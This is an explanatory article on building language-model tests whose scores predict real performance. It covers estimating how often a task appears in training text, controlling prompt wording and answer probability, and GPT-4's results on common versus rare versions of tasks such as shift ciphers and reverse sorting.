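# Designing language model tests that account for task frequency in training text and for prompt wording

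## What predictive validity means and why training text matters

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. People use these models to write code, summarise reports and answer questions. Nobody can test a model on everything its users will ask, so a test covers only a small part of that work, and its score is useful to the extent that it predicts how well the model does on the rest.

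Decoding a shift cipher is a simple task that shows how the prediction can go wrong. The cipher hides a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and moving the letters back recovers it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a sentence shifted by 13 places, and GPT-4 correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When they shifted the same sentence by 12 places, GPT-4 incorrectly decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

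The steps for undoing both shifts are the same, so a person who can undo one can undo the other. But members of online forums use the 13-place shift, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it appears over 100 times more often in Internet text than the 12-place shift. In the journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the same gap beyond the single sentence. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages at a shift of 13 and fewer than 3% at a shift of 12. A tester who had tried only rot-13 would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-4 handles shift ciphers.

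### Pretraining, prompts and benchmarks

Pretraining is the longest stage of a model's training. The developer gathers a pretraining corpus, mostly text from the Internet, and the model works through it passage by passage. At each position it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "I wrote a", for example, "letter" should get a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this word would get a higher probability next time. To write text, the model draws a word from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

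Internet text contains examples of many tasks. A page with "17 + 34 = 51" gives a model trained on it practice at addition, and a paragraph that begins "In summary" gives it practice at summarising. Task frequency, meaning how often examples of a task appear in the training text, is therefore a rough measure of how much practice the model has had at that task.

A prompt is the text a user or tester types in. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. Each question is an item, and items belong to tasks. For example, decoding rot-13 is a task, and one encoded sentence is an item. To check a forecast, researchers hold out some results from the data they base it on. They may hold out items (new sentences in the same cipher), whole tasks (a cipher with a shift of 12, or a task without ciphers), or models (a system released after the forecast).

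For a long time, AI researchers mostly faced the easiest of these cases. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) describes a convention dating back to the late 1980s: researchers split one dataset in two, train a system on one part and report its accuracy on the other. Because both parts come from the same source, researchers have good reason to expect similar accuracy on more data of that sort. That reason no longer holds for a general-purpose language model, because users give it tasks that no tester sampled.

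### Predictive, incremental and construct validity

Anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is already making a prediction about future cases, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out. Psychologists, who have built tests for prediction for a century, put a number on how good such predictions are. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, define predictive validity as the correlation between a test score *X* and a criterion *Y*, the outside result that the test is supposed to predict. With language models, *X* might be a benchmark score and *Y* the share of real customer queries that a model resolves, with the correlation taken across a group of models. For a test whose score is the sum of *n* items, the correlation is

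$$\rho_{XY}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,\rho_{iY}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,\rho_{ij}}}$$

where σᵢ is the spread of scores on item *i*, ρᵢY is that item's correlation with the criterion, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between items *i* and *j*. The top line grows when items track the criterion. The bottom line grows when items duplicate one another. Take two items of equal spread that each correlate 0.3 with the criterion. If they correlate 0.8 with each other, the two-item test has a predictive validity of about 0.32; if they correlate only 0.1, it rises to about 0.40. An item on a rare task may thus earn its place because it behaves unlike the others. The price, as Smits and colleagues note, is that the total score of such a mixed test can be hard to interpret.

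A test can rank models well but predict their accuracy badly, because a constant difference between test and criterion scores does not affect the correlation. If every model scored exactly thirty points lower on the criterion than on the test, the correlation would be 1, but a buyer who expected the test score in daily use would be disappointed. Both the ranking and the accuracy of the predicted scores are therefore worth checking.

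Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a measure adds to what was already known. In the usual form it is a difference in explained variance, where *R*² is the share of the variation in *Y* that the predictors account for:

$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{\text{baseline}+X}-R^2_{\text{baseline}}$$

University admissions are a familiar example. *Admission testing for higher education* followed several cohorts of applicants and found that school grades and a test based on a sample of the curriculum together explained 37% of the variance in first-year grades. The test added 12 percentage points to what school grades explained alone.

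The baseline for language models has to be demanding because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns warns that tests meant to measure a specific ability can turn out to be proxies for model size. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, therefore ask whether a benchmark improves prediction beyond model size and scores on unrelated benchmarks. Developers of the leading models mostly do not publish model sizes, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusts for release date instead.

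Even a demanding baseline can mislead if it is noisy. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths. When they controlled for recorded temperature, sales and deaths were no longer correlated. When they controlled instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, a correlation of 0.33 remained, and ice-cream sales looked like a useful extra predictor of deaths. Larger samples make this error more likely. Benchmark scores are also imprecise, so a new test may improve a forecast merely because it is a second imperfect measure of general ability. The improvement is still useful for forecasting, but a researcher who attributes it to the test's handling of rare tasks may be wrong.

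Construct validity, unlike predictive validity, concerns whether a test measures the thing it names. According to the short history in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), psychologists first called a test valid for whatever it predicted, and introduced construct validity later for attributes that have no single criterion. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to language models with the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems meant to represent "multi-step mathematical reasoning". If GSM8K scores correlated strongly with accuracy at summarising contracts only because large models are better at both, GSM8K would have high predictive validity for that work, but almost no incremental validity for anyone who knew the models' sizes. The correlation would also be no evidence that GSM8K measures mathematical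 reasoning.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends first deciding whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A forecast of how well a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on is a claim about a criterion.

### The teleological argument

A correlation can show that a test predicts poorly without showing which items would improve it. McCoy and colleagues offer a way to choose those items, which they call the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal. They consider what a system developed to do and how that would affect it when people use it for something else. They compare this to the human spine, which evolved from a body plan for walking on four legs and causes problems for an animal that walks on two. A language model's original task is to predict the next word of Internet text using a neural network.

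McCoy and colleagues then set out the job in terms of probability. Given an input, the model should find the output with the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, that is the output for which this product is largest:

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate answer fits the question. The output probability, P(output), is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. In a cipher with a known shift, only one sentence fits the coded message. Every other sentence has a true likelihood of zero, so output probability should make no difference.

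But a trained network has only an estimate of the likelihood. Say the hidden sentence is "She fed the cot", and the model's estimate is 0.9 for that sentence and 0.1 for "She fed the cat". If the sentence about the cat is 100 times more common as text, the products are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 100, and the wrong answer wins easily. (The figures are invented. McCoy and colleagues do not suppose that a network carries out this calculation, only that its behaviour should resemble that of a system that did.)

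Three predictions follow, all for tasks where the correct answer does not depend on probability:

- **Task frequency.** Models should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, because fewer examples in training leave a noisier estimate of the likelihood.
- **Output probability.** Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text, because P(output) sways the choice whenever the model has any uncertainty, and it nearly always has some.
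- **Input probability.** Models should sometimes do better when the question itself is probable text, but this effect should be weaker and less regular.

McCoy and colleagues expect input probability to matter less because neural networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble old ones. An input's familiarity should matter mostly when the model needs to have seen that exact input before, as with a question about a public figure's date of birth. Generalising to a new task is harder, so they expect task frequency to matter routinely.

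They predict that X is harder than Y for a language model, never that a language model cannot do X. Better prompting, a larger model or permission to run computer code may raise accuracy on both tasks, and if both reach 100%, accuracy no longer shows the difference. They also don't claim that next-word prediction explains everything about a model, or that people are immune to similar effects. A training goal can affect a system that does much more than the goal requires, so their view is compatible with *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), which argues that the phrase "just next token predictors" understates what these systems do.

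Two parts of the argument are less secure. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that learns statistically would probably be sensitive to task frequency, so finding that sensitivity does not show that next-word prediction causes it. The advice to include rare tasks in a test is the same either way. They also set aside the later training that makes a model follow instructions, on the grounds that pretraining is much longer, but a short stage of training could still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) gives some support for setting it aside, reporting that o1, a later OpenAI model, still did better when the correct answer was probable text. The argument gives only the direction of each effect, so testers have to measure its size for a given model and task.

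### What tests of desired abilities leave out

Most benchmark designers start by deciding what they want a model to do and then collect examples of it, a practice McCoy and colleagues call desideratum-focused evaluation. The same list of desired abilities would serve for any system, whatever its training, so it doesn't help the designer predict where a language model in particular is likely to fail.

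McCoy and colleagues use rot-13 as an example. The obvious test is to encode many sentences from ordinary text and count how many the model decodes. Improbable sentences are rare in ordinary text, so failures on them barely lower the score. If two sentences in a hundred are improbable and the model fails only on those, it still scores 98%, and a tester would not suspect a pattern. A more careful tester might add checks, for instance on punctuation or on letters that wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. That tester would probably not check whether accuracy depends on how ordinary the hidden sentence is, because a person decoding rot-13 would not think of that as part of the task. Sampling real cipher messages of every kind would also hide the model's weakness on rare shifts, because the sample would contain over a hundred rot-13 messages for each one with a shift of 12.

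McCoy and colleagues do not want to abolish tests of desired abilities. There is also a good case for testing on a natural sample of text. If users will send the model the same kinds of text in the same proportions, its average score on the sample is the right forecast of its performance. The forecast becomes less reliable when use differs from the sample.

### Two ways a test can mislead

One such difference is the mix of common and rare tasks. Suppose a model gets 90% of common tasks right and 30% of rare ones. A benchmark with 95% common tasks gives it a score of 87%, but a firm whose work is half common and half rare will see 60%. Both figures are correct, but the benchmark is a poor guide for that firm. Bean and colleagues give a real example of a skewed mix in AIME, a mathematics competition that testers have reused as a benchmark. Because the competition bars calculators, its problems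 use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model does with larger numbers.

The other difference is in the wording. An examiner of human candidates has little reason to ask the same question in several phrasings. But a language model learned from sequences of words, and McCoy and colleagues expect its answers to vary when the same idea is phrased differently. A benchmark that phrases each item one way samples only one of the many wordings users might choose. If that wording happens to suit the model, the score will be too high for most users, and if it suits one model better than another, the comparison between them will also be off. Adding more items of the same sort in the same phrasing makes the score more precise, but it will still reflect a mix of tasks and a wording that the user may never encounter.

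## Estimating how often a task appears in training text

A tester who wants to control the mix of common and rare tasks first has to find out which are common. This is fairly easy for words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) counted how often words and short phrases appeared in the corpora used to train their models.

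Tasks are harder to count because examples of them usually are not labeled, as McCoy and colleagues point out. Someone who decodes a rot-13 message on a forum may never write the word "cipher". The same task also takes many forms. Addition appears as a written sum, a sentence about two bags of apples and the last line of a restaurant bill. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives this variety as the reason for inserting artificial tasks into training text at a known rate instead of counting natural ones. The boundaries between tasks are also sometimes unclear. A page that lists laptops in order of price might count as practice at sorting, comparing numbers or giving advice.

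Researchers estimate how often a task appears in training text by counting something else that they expect to rise and fall with it, such as a phrase people use when they talk about the task.

### Counting phrases that name a task

McCoy and colleagues estimated how often tasks appear by searching for lists of phrases. For shift ciphers, they searched C4, a corpus of web pages, for "shift cipher", its synonym "Caesar cipher", and every label from "rot1" to "rot25", with and without a hyphen. They also searched for "the next letter in the alphabet" and "the previous letter in the alphabet", which people use to describe shifts of one place. Then they read the matches, discarded unrelated ones, such as those about a gene named ROT2, and sorted the rest by the size of the shift. They counted each document once, however often it mentioned the cipher. Their estimate of how much more common rot-13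 is than a shift of 12 comes from this search.

They also searched for the encoded text itself by looking for common words in shifted form, but too many of the matches were false. For example, shifting each letter of "stop" back by one gives "rsno", which appears in C4 as the abbreviation of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

The counts can be small, as they are for Pig Latin, a children's language game. Players move the consonants at the start of a word to its end and add "-ay", so "pig" becomes "igpay". They disagree about words that start with a vowel, so "apple" can become "appleway", "appleay", "appleyay" or "applehay". McCoy and colleagues collected every text containing "pig latin" from C4 and the Pile, another large public corpus, kept those that stated a rule or gave examples that made the rule clear, and counted each variant.

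| Ending | Count in the Pile | Share | Count in C4 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -way | 68 | 46% | 32 | 43% |
| -ay | 46 | 31% | 22 | 29% |
| -yay | 26 | 18% | 12 | 16% |
| -hay | 8 | 5% | 9 | 12% |
| Total | 148 | | 75 | |

The order is the same in both corpora, and the shares of the three more common endings agree closely. The rarest ending is less certain. In the Pile, -way is 8.5 times as common as -hay, but in C4 it is only 3.6 times as common. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. For two counts *a* and *b*, a rough 95% interval for their ratio is

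$$\frac{a}{b}\times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/a+1/b}}$$

which gives about 4 to 18 for the Pile and about 2 to 7 for C4. The intervals overlap, so the corpora do not contradict each other, but neither of them pins the ratio down. The formula also treats every mention as independent. Web pages copy from one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

For sorting, McCoy and colleagues counted phrases in C4. "In alphabetical order" appeared 95,492 times and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, so they estimate that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common. The gap was much smaller for numbers, with 31,378 uses of "in descending order" and 21,562 of "in ascending order", a ratio of about 1.5. As they note, people may not mention an order that they regard as the default. A book's index, for example, is in alphabetical order but is not labeled that way. If such omissions are common, 150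 is too low, and ascending order might even be more common than descending order.

The method needs only a corpus and a list of phrases, and its output is best read as a ratio between variants. That ratio stays the same if the phrases miss half the examples of every variant, but it is wrong if they miss a larger share of one variant than another. McCoy and colleagues also had to assume that people demonstrate a variant about as often as they mention it, because checking every page for examples would have made an already laborious search longer. This assumption matters because a model probably learns little about decoding from a page that names rot-13 but shows no encoded text. The result also depends on whose usage the corpus records. In a 2003 survey by Vaux and Nevins, which McCoy and colleagues used for comparison, many more people preferred -ay than -way.

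### Searching an indexed corpus

Scanning a whole corpus for each new phrase is slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine that counts any exact string in a corpus of over a trillion tokens in about 20 milliseconds. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a word or a piece of one.)

The engine relies on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. If the whole corpus were "banana", reading from each of its six letters to the end would give, in alphabetical order, "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". To count "an", the engine finds the first and last strings that begin with those letters. These are "ana" and "anana", which are adjacent in the list, so the count is two. Because the list is sorted, the engine can halve the search range at every step, and searching 1.4 trillion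 positions takes only about 40 steps. However, the index takes up 7 bytes per token, which is 3.5 times the size of the tokenised text. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens, including C4 and the Pile.

A tester can also ask how often two strings appear near each other, for instance "Pig Latin" and "appleway". Here the limits in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation of its public search service, matter:

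- The strings must lie within 100 tokens of each other by default, and within 1,000 at most. An exercise at the top of a long page and its answer at the bottom will not count as a pair.
- If one of the strings has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. Users can raise this limit to 500,000.
- Matches follow token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter.

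The sampling can produce false zeros, and the documentation gives "birds AND oil" as an example. If ten million documents contain "birds" and 100 of them have "oil" nearby, a random sample of 50,000 "birds" documents would contain half a match on average, so the service would return zero more often than not. Each result includes a flag showing whether the count is exact. A tester who needs exact counts of common strings can run the search locally, since infini-gram's *Python Package* sets no hard upper limit on the distance or the number of matches.

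Searches of training text can miss variants and synonyms of a term. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well word counts alone could answer multiple-choice questions about medical diagnoses. They counted how often each candidate diagnosis appeared near the patient's symptoms in a training corpus. They searched for each term with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space, because each version splits into different tokens, but they did not search for synonyms. In one question, the symptom "throbbing headache" never appeared near the correct diagnosis, "hypertensive emergency". When they added "pounding headache" and two other synonyms, the correct diagnosis rose from fourth place to first. Imperfect counts can still be informative. Even without synonyms, the counts picked the right diagnosis out of five in 46.7% of 719 questions, compared with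 44.1% for OLMo Instruct 7B, a model trained on the same corpus.

String counts are less informative when the strings have little to do with the task. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, cut each question into runs of one to five tokens and averaged the runs' counts in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. One question asked which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on "Feb 21, 1848". "Manifesto", which is three tokens long, appears about 1.6 million times in the corpus, and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times. Neither count measures how often people ask who wrote a book. Both measure content frequency, which is how often the words and numbers inside an item appear, and a rare task can involve common words. On general-knowledge questions, the averages separated right answers from wrong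 ones only slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a newer index, removes the problem of token boundaries by indexing raw characters. Compression keeps the index to less than half the size of the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three snapshots of the web from early 2025. Searches take seconds instead of milliseconds, but that is fast enough for counting a few hundred phrases.

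### Counting inside the training batches

Developers cut the documents in a corpus into sequences of fixed length and train the model on batches of these sequences. If a cut separates a question from its answer, the model never processes them together, but a search of the whole document would still count them as a pair.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, avoided this by counting in the batches themselves. This was possible because the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, publishes the training text and the tools to recreate the batches in order. The researchers took about 10,000 names and terms, such as "France" and "Paris", from a collection of facts and searched roughly 2 trillion tokens for them. They counted one co-occurrence whenever two terms appeared in the same sequence. The search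 took about a day on 900 processors.

The output is a running total, so a researcher can look up how often a pair of terms had appeared in OLMo's training text by, for example, a tenth of the way through training, and compare that with what the model could do at that point. For the finished model, counting by batch changes the totals little. When Merullo and colleagues compared their totals with counts from whole documents, the slope of the line relating the two was 0.94, meaning that the document counts were slightly too high. A tester who only needs final counts can therefore search documents. The bigger drawback is that very few developers publish their batches. Merullo and colleagues could not count by batch for GPT-J, an open model trained on the Pile, so they used document counts instead. Their search counted facts, and a tester who wanted to count tasks this way would still need a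 list of strings that mark each task.

### Pairing phrases from questions and answers

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found a way to derive such strings from solved examples of the task. For translation, an example would be an English sentence and its French version. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the input and the output of each example into short runs of words.
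2. Pair every run from the input with every run from the output.
3. Use a text-embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, to keep only the pairs that are close in meaning, such as "cheese" and "fromage".
4. Count the documents in the corpus that contain both halves of a pair.

Adding up these counts for all the pairs in a test item gives a rough measure of how much related practice the corpus offers. Wang and colleagues also turn them into a probability. For an input phrase *x* and an output phrase *y*,

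$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\text{documents containing both } x \text{ and } y}{\text{occurrences of } x}$$

If "cheese" appeared 10,000 times and 200 documents contained both words, the estimate for "fromage" would be 0.02. They counted the pairs with a slower tool that searches whole documents, because infini-gram's approximate counts sometimes missed rare pairs.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, using trivia questions, exam questions on many subjects, translation and grade-school mathematics. For trivia, the probabilities from the pairs had a rank correlation above 0.35 with the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers, but there was no significant correlation for translation or mathematics. They interpret this to mean that models recall trivia from their training text and generalise more when they translate or calculate. But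 the pairs may also be a worse measure of practice at mathematics, since two word problems can require the same steps without sharing phrases, and shared phrases can appear in documents that don't solve any problem.

There is some evidence that the pairs pick out relevant text. Wang and colleagues estimated how much training on a given document improved a model's performance on trivia, exam questions and translation. Documents with both halves of a pair helped more than documents with only the answer phrase, though the difference was smallest for translation. They sampled only 50 documents per test item because the calculation takes a lot of computing. Users of the method must also choose how close in meaning a pair has to be, and a looser threshold lets in more pairs unrelated to the task.

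### Inferring frequency from inside the model

If the corpus is secret but the model's parameters are public, there may be traces of the frequencies in the model. Merullo and colleagues looked for them in its representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text it processes. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For some kinds of fact, a single linear formula turns the representation **s** of nearly any subject into the representation **o** of the right object:

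$$\mathbf{o}\approx W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

Here the matrix *W* and the vector **b** are the same for every musician. To test whether such a formula captures what the model does, the researchers used it to edit the subject's representation and recorded how often the answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

The edits worked better for facts that were common in training. Across kinds of fact, their success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and object had appeared together. It passed 90% once that average reached about 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. It made no difference whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training. The threshold may be lower for larger models, but with only three models this is a guess. If it is, the same count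 represents more effective training for a larger model.

Merullo and colleagues then predicted frequency from the representations. They trained a regression model on data from OLMo, for which they knew the true counts, using measures of how well the linear formula worked and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For kinds of fact excluded from the regression's training data, about 70% of its estimates for single terms were within a factor of ten of the true count. When they applied it to GPT-J without using any counts from the Pile, the figure was 65%, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

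The remaining errors can be huge. The regression estimated that the Pile mentions the constellation Boötes 974,550 times, but the true count was 2,817. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the researchers used Prince William as the subject and 131 when they used Prince Harry. Estimates of how often two terms appear together, which are closer to what someone testing tasks would need, were hardly better than guessing the average.

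Using these estimates to show that frequency affects accuracy is partly circular, because the regression infers that a term was common partly from how well the model handles facts about it. A model's better performance on "common" items would therefore partly reflect how the estimates were made. The estimates are safer for choosing which items to include in a test. They also require access to the model's representations, so they cannot be made for models that outsiders can use only through a chat window or a programming interface.

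### Practice that web counts miss

Most leading developers do not disclose their training text, so McCoy and colleagues had to assume that the variants of each task are about as common in GPT-4's corpus as in C4. Pig Latin counts in the Pile are similar to those in C4, which makes the assumption more plausible but only shows that two public corpora resemble each other. A developer may have filtered the web differently, or bought books and code that neither corpus contains.

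Developers can also add synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. If a developer generated 10,000 Pig Latin exercises, they would outnumber the 75 usable mentions in C4 by more than 100 to 1, and a web search would not reveal them. Instruction tuning, in which a model trains on requests paired with good answers, may also contain many examples of tasks that people rarely write out online. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and a scoring program or a person rewards the better attempts. The model writes most of the text used in this stage, so that text appears in no public corpus. In all these stages, developers probably favour tasks they care about, such as coding and mathematics. A web count is therefore most likely to underestimate practice on tasks with commercial value, and is more reliable for oddities like rot-12.

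Some matches may be copies of test items. Xu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the items they checked in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, appeared in web text. A model that has seen the items may remember the answers, which is different from having practised the task.

Even a perfect count would not show how much a model learned from the examples. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages in which they could set how often a property occurred. They found that simply correlating frequency with performance led to wrong conclusions, because other features of the text varied along with frequency. In natural text, practice at one task may also help with another. For example, what a model learns about the alphabet from thousands of rot-13 messages could help it with rot-12.

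### What to report with a count

Readers can judge a frequency estimate only if the test designer describes how it was made. The designer should first name the corpus, give its version and size, and say whether it is the model's own training text or a stand-in. If it is a stand-in, repeating the count in a second corpus, as McCoy and colleagues did for Pig Latin, gives an initial idea of how much the choice of corpus affects the estimate. The designer should also say which later stages of training the count leaves out.

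Designers should report the exact strings they searched for, with spellings and synonyms, the maximum distance between paired strings, and whether the tool counted documents or occurrences, so that someone else can rerun the query. They should also label approximate counts and rerun any approximate count of zero with a larger sample before calling a task absent.

The designer can then estimate how many matches are real by checking a random sample by hand. Suppose a query returns 1,000 matches, and 120 of a random 200 are examples of the task. The best estimate is 600 examples among the matches, with a 95% interval of roughly 530 to 670. This corrects for false matches but not for examples that the query missed. To estimate those, the designer can collect 50 examples in another way, such as browsing puzzle forums within the same corpus, and see how many the query finds.

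The stated uncertainty should cover all of this, and it will often be so wide that only the order of magnitude is reliable. That is enough for many comparisons. If the count for either phrase were off by a factor of ten, alphabetical order would still be at least 15 times as common as reverse order. Descending and ascending order differ by a factor of only 1.5, so a designer should treat them as about equally common.

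## Comparing common and rare versions of the same task

Once a tester knows roughly how common two tasks are, they can check whether a model does better on the common one. The tasks need to be similar in difficulty, because otherwise difficulty could explain a gap in performance. Proofs, for example, are rarer than emails in Internet text but also harder to write. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared common and rare versions of the same task, with both versions requiring the same operations.

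### Building a matched pair

With shift ciphers as the example, the design has five steps:

1. Choose two versions that need the same operations. To decode a shift of 13 or a shift of 2, a model has to count back through the alphabet.
2. Check that one version is much more common. By the phrase counts described above, rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2.
3. Match the items. McCoy and colleagues encoded the same 100 sentences from a news site in each cipher, so the correct answers were identical.
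4. Write the prompts to the same pattern. Each prompt stated the size of the shift and showed one sentence with its encoded form.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the two versions.

For some pairs of tasks, the tester can match the inputs or the answers, but not both. In one pair, the common formula, (9/5)*x* + 32, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one, (7/5)*x* + 31, has no special use. The same input gives different answers in the two formulas, and one answer might be a more familiar number. To get the same answer, the tester has to use different inputs. For example, 15 in the first formula and 20 in the second both give 59. McCoy and colleagues ran the comparison with matched inputs and with matched answers.

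Matching also makes the comparison more precise. If the same *n* sentences appear in both versions, the tester can count the sentences that the model decodes only in the common version (*b*) and only in the rare version (*c*). The gap in accuracy and its standard error are then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 100 sentences, *b* = 50 and *c* = 1, the gap is 49 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. Sentences that the model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, do not affect the gap.

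### What GPT-4 did in 2023

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 with basic prompts, without asking it to reason step by step. Newer models have long outperformed GPT-4, so these results are mainly useful for showing what the test design can detect.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
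| Applying a formula | (9/5)*x* + 32 | 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encoding a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | "Boar Etruscan" | 13% |

Boar Etruscan is an invented variant of Pig Latin that adds "-uv" where Pig Latin adds "-ay", so "main" becomes "ainmuv" instead of "ainmay". The figures for the formulas come from the test with matched inputs. With matched answers, GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and again 0% on the rare one. (The prompts gave the formula without mentioning Celsius. Adding the word would change the wording as well, which calls for a design that varies both.)

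The ciphers give the clearest result. GPT-4 scored 82% at a shift of 1, 2% at a shift of 2 and 76% at a shift of 3. If difficulty grew with the number of letters to count, accuracy at a shift of 2 would lie between the other two scores. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in C4. A shift of 1 is the simplest example to give, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

The C4 counts separated the easy shifts from the hard ones but did not put the easy ones in the right order. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. People mostly use rot-13 on forums, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear more in texts that explain ciphers.

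Sorting numbers helps test whether models do worse at reverse alphabetical order simply because they are bad at sorting backwards. If so, they should also do worse at descending order than ascending order. These two orders are about equally common in C4, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. The older GPT-3.5 scored 66% and 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but its score fell from 76% on alphabetical order to 15% on reverse alphabetical order. A pair of tasks with similar frequencies is easy to add to any test of this kind, and is useful because a large gap between them would suggest that something other than frequency affects performance.

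In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models did better on first-letter acronyms and alphabetical order than on the rare versions of those tasks. Claude 3 also decoded some rare cipher shifts well, though its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13. Several other comparisons showed no significant gap, often because the model failed at both versions. Gemini 1.0, for example, scored close to 0% on every cipher. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers considerably, but it still did better on common shifts than on rare ones.

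### Keeping the answers equally probable

A gap between two versions can also arise because one version's answers are more probable than the other's. To measure this effect, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher fixed at rot-13 and varied the sentence to be decoded. They started with ordinary news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some words with unlikely ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffled the result to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They used GPT-2, an older model, to calculate the probability of each sentence, and checked that the encoded inputs were about equally probable in all three sets.

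GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The task was the same, so its frequency cannot explain the 38-point difference. If a tester had used ordinary sentences for one cipher and shuffled ones for another, the result would have looked like a strong effect of task frequency even if the two ciphers were equally common.

Improbable answers lower accuracy more on some tasks than on others. GPT-4's accuracy at putting a reversed list of words back in order fell from 97% to 53% when the answer was improbable, and its accuracy at decoding Pig Latin fell from 83% to 28%. For acronyms, it fell only from 76% to 67%. A tester therefore cannot correct for improbable answers by subtracting a standard amount, and has to make the answers equally probable in the common and rare versions of each task.

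GPT-4's errors also fit the explanation that it leans towards probable text. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but less likely word. In one sentence, names were "chanted" for security reasons, and GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". On these sentences, it produced the more probable version more often than the correct one. It nearly always failed to decode a shift of 10, and its answers for that shift included the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

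GPT-4 was better at counting the items in a list when the correct count was a common number, such as 30, than when it was a rarer one, such as 29. But larger numbers also tend to be rarer, and longer lists are harder to count. To separate the effects of frequency and length, McCoy and colleagues picked numbers at least twice as common as the numbers on either side, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on its neighbours. The average list length was therefore the same for common and rare answers, and GPT-4 still did much better on the common ones.

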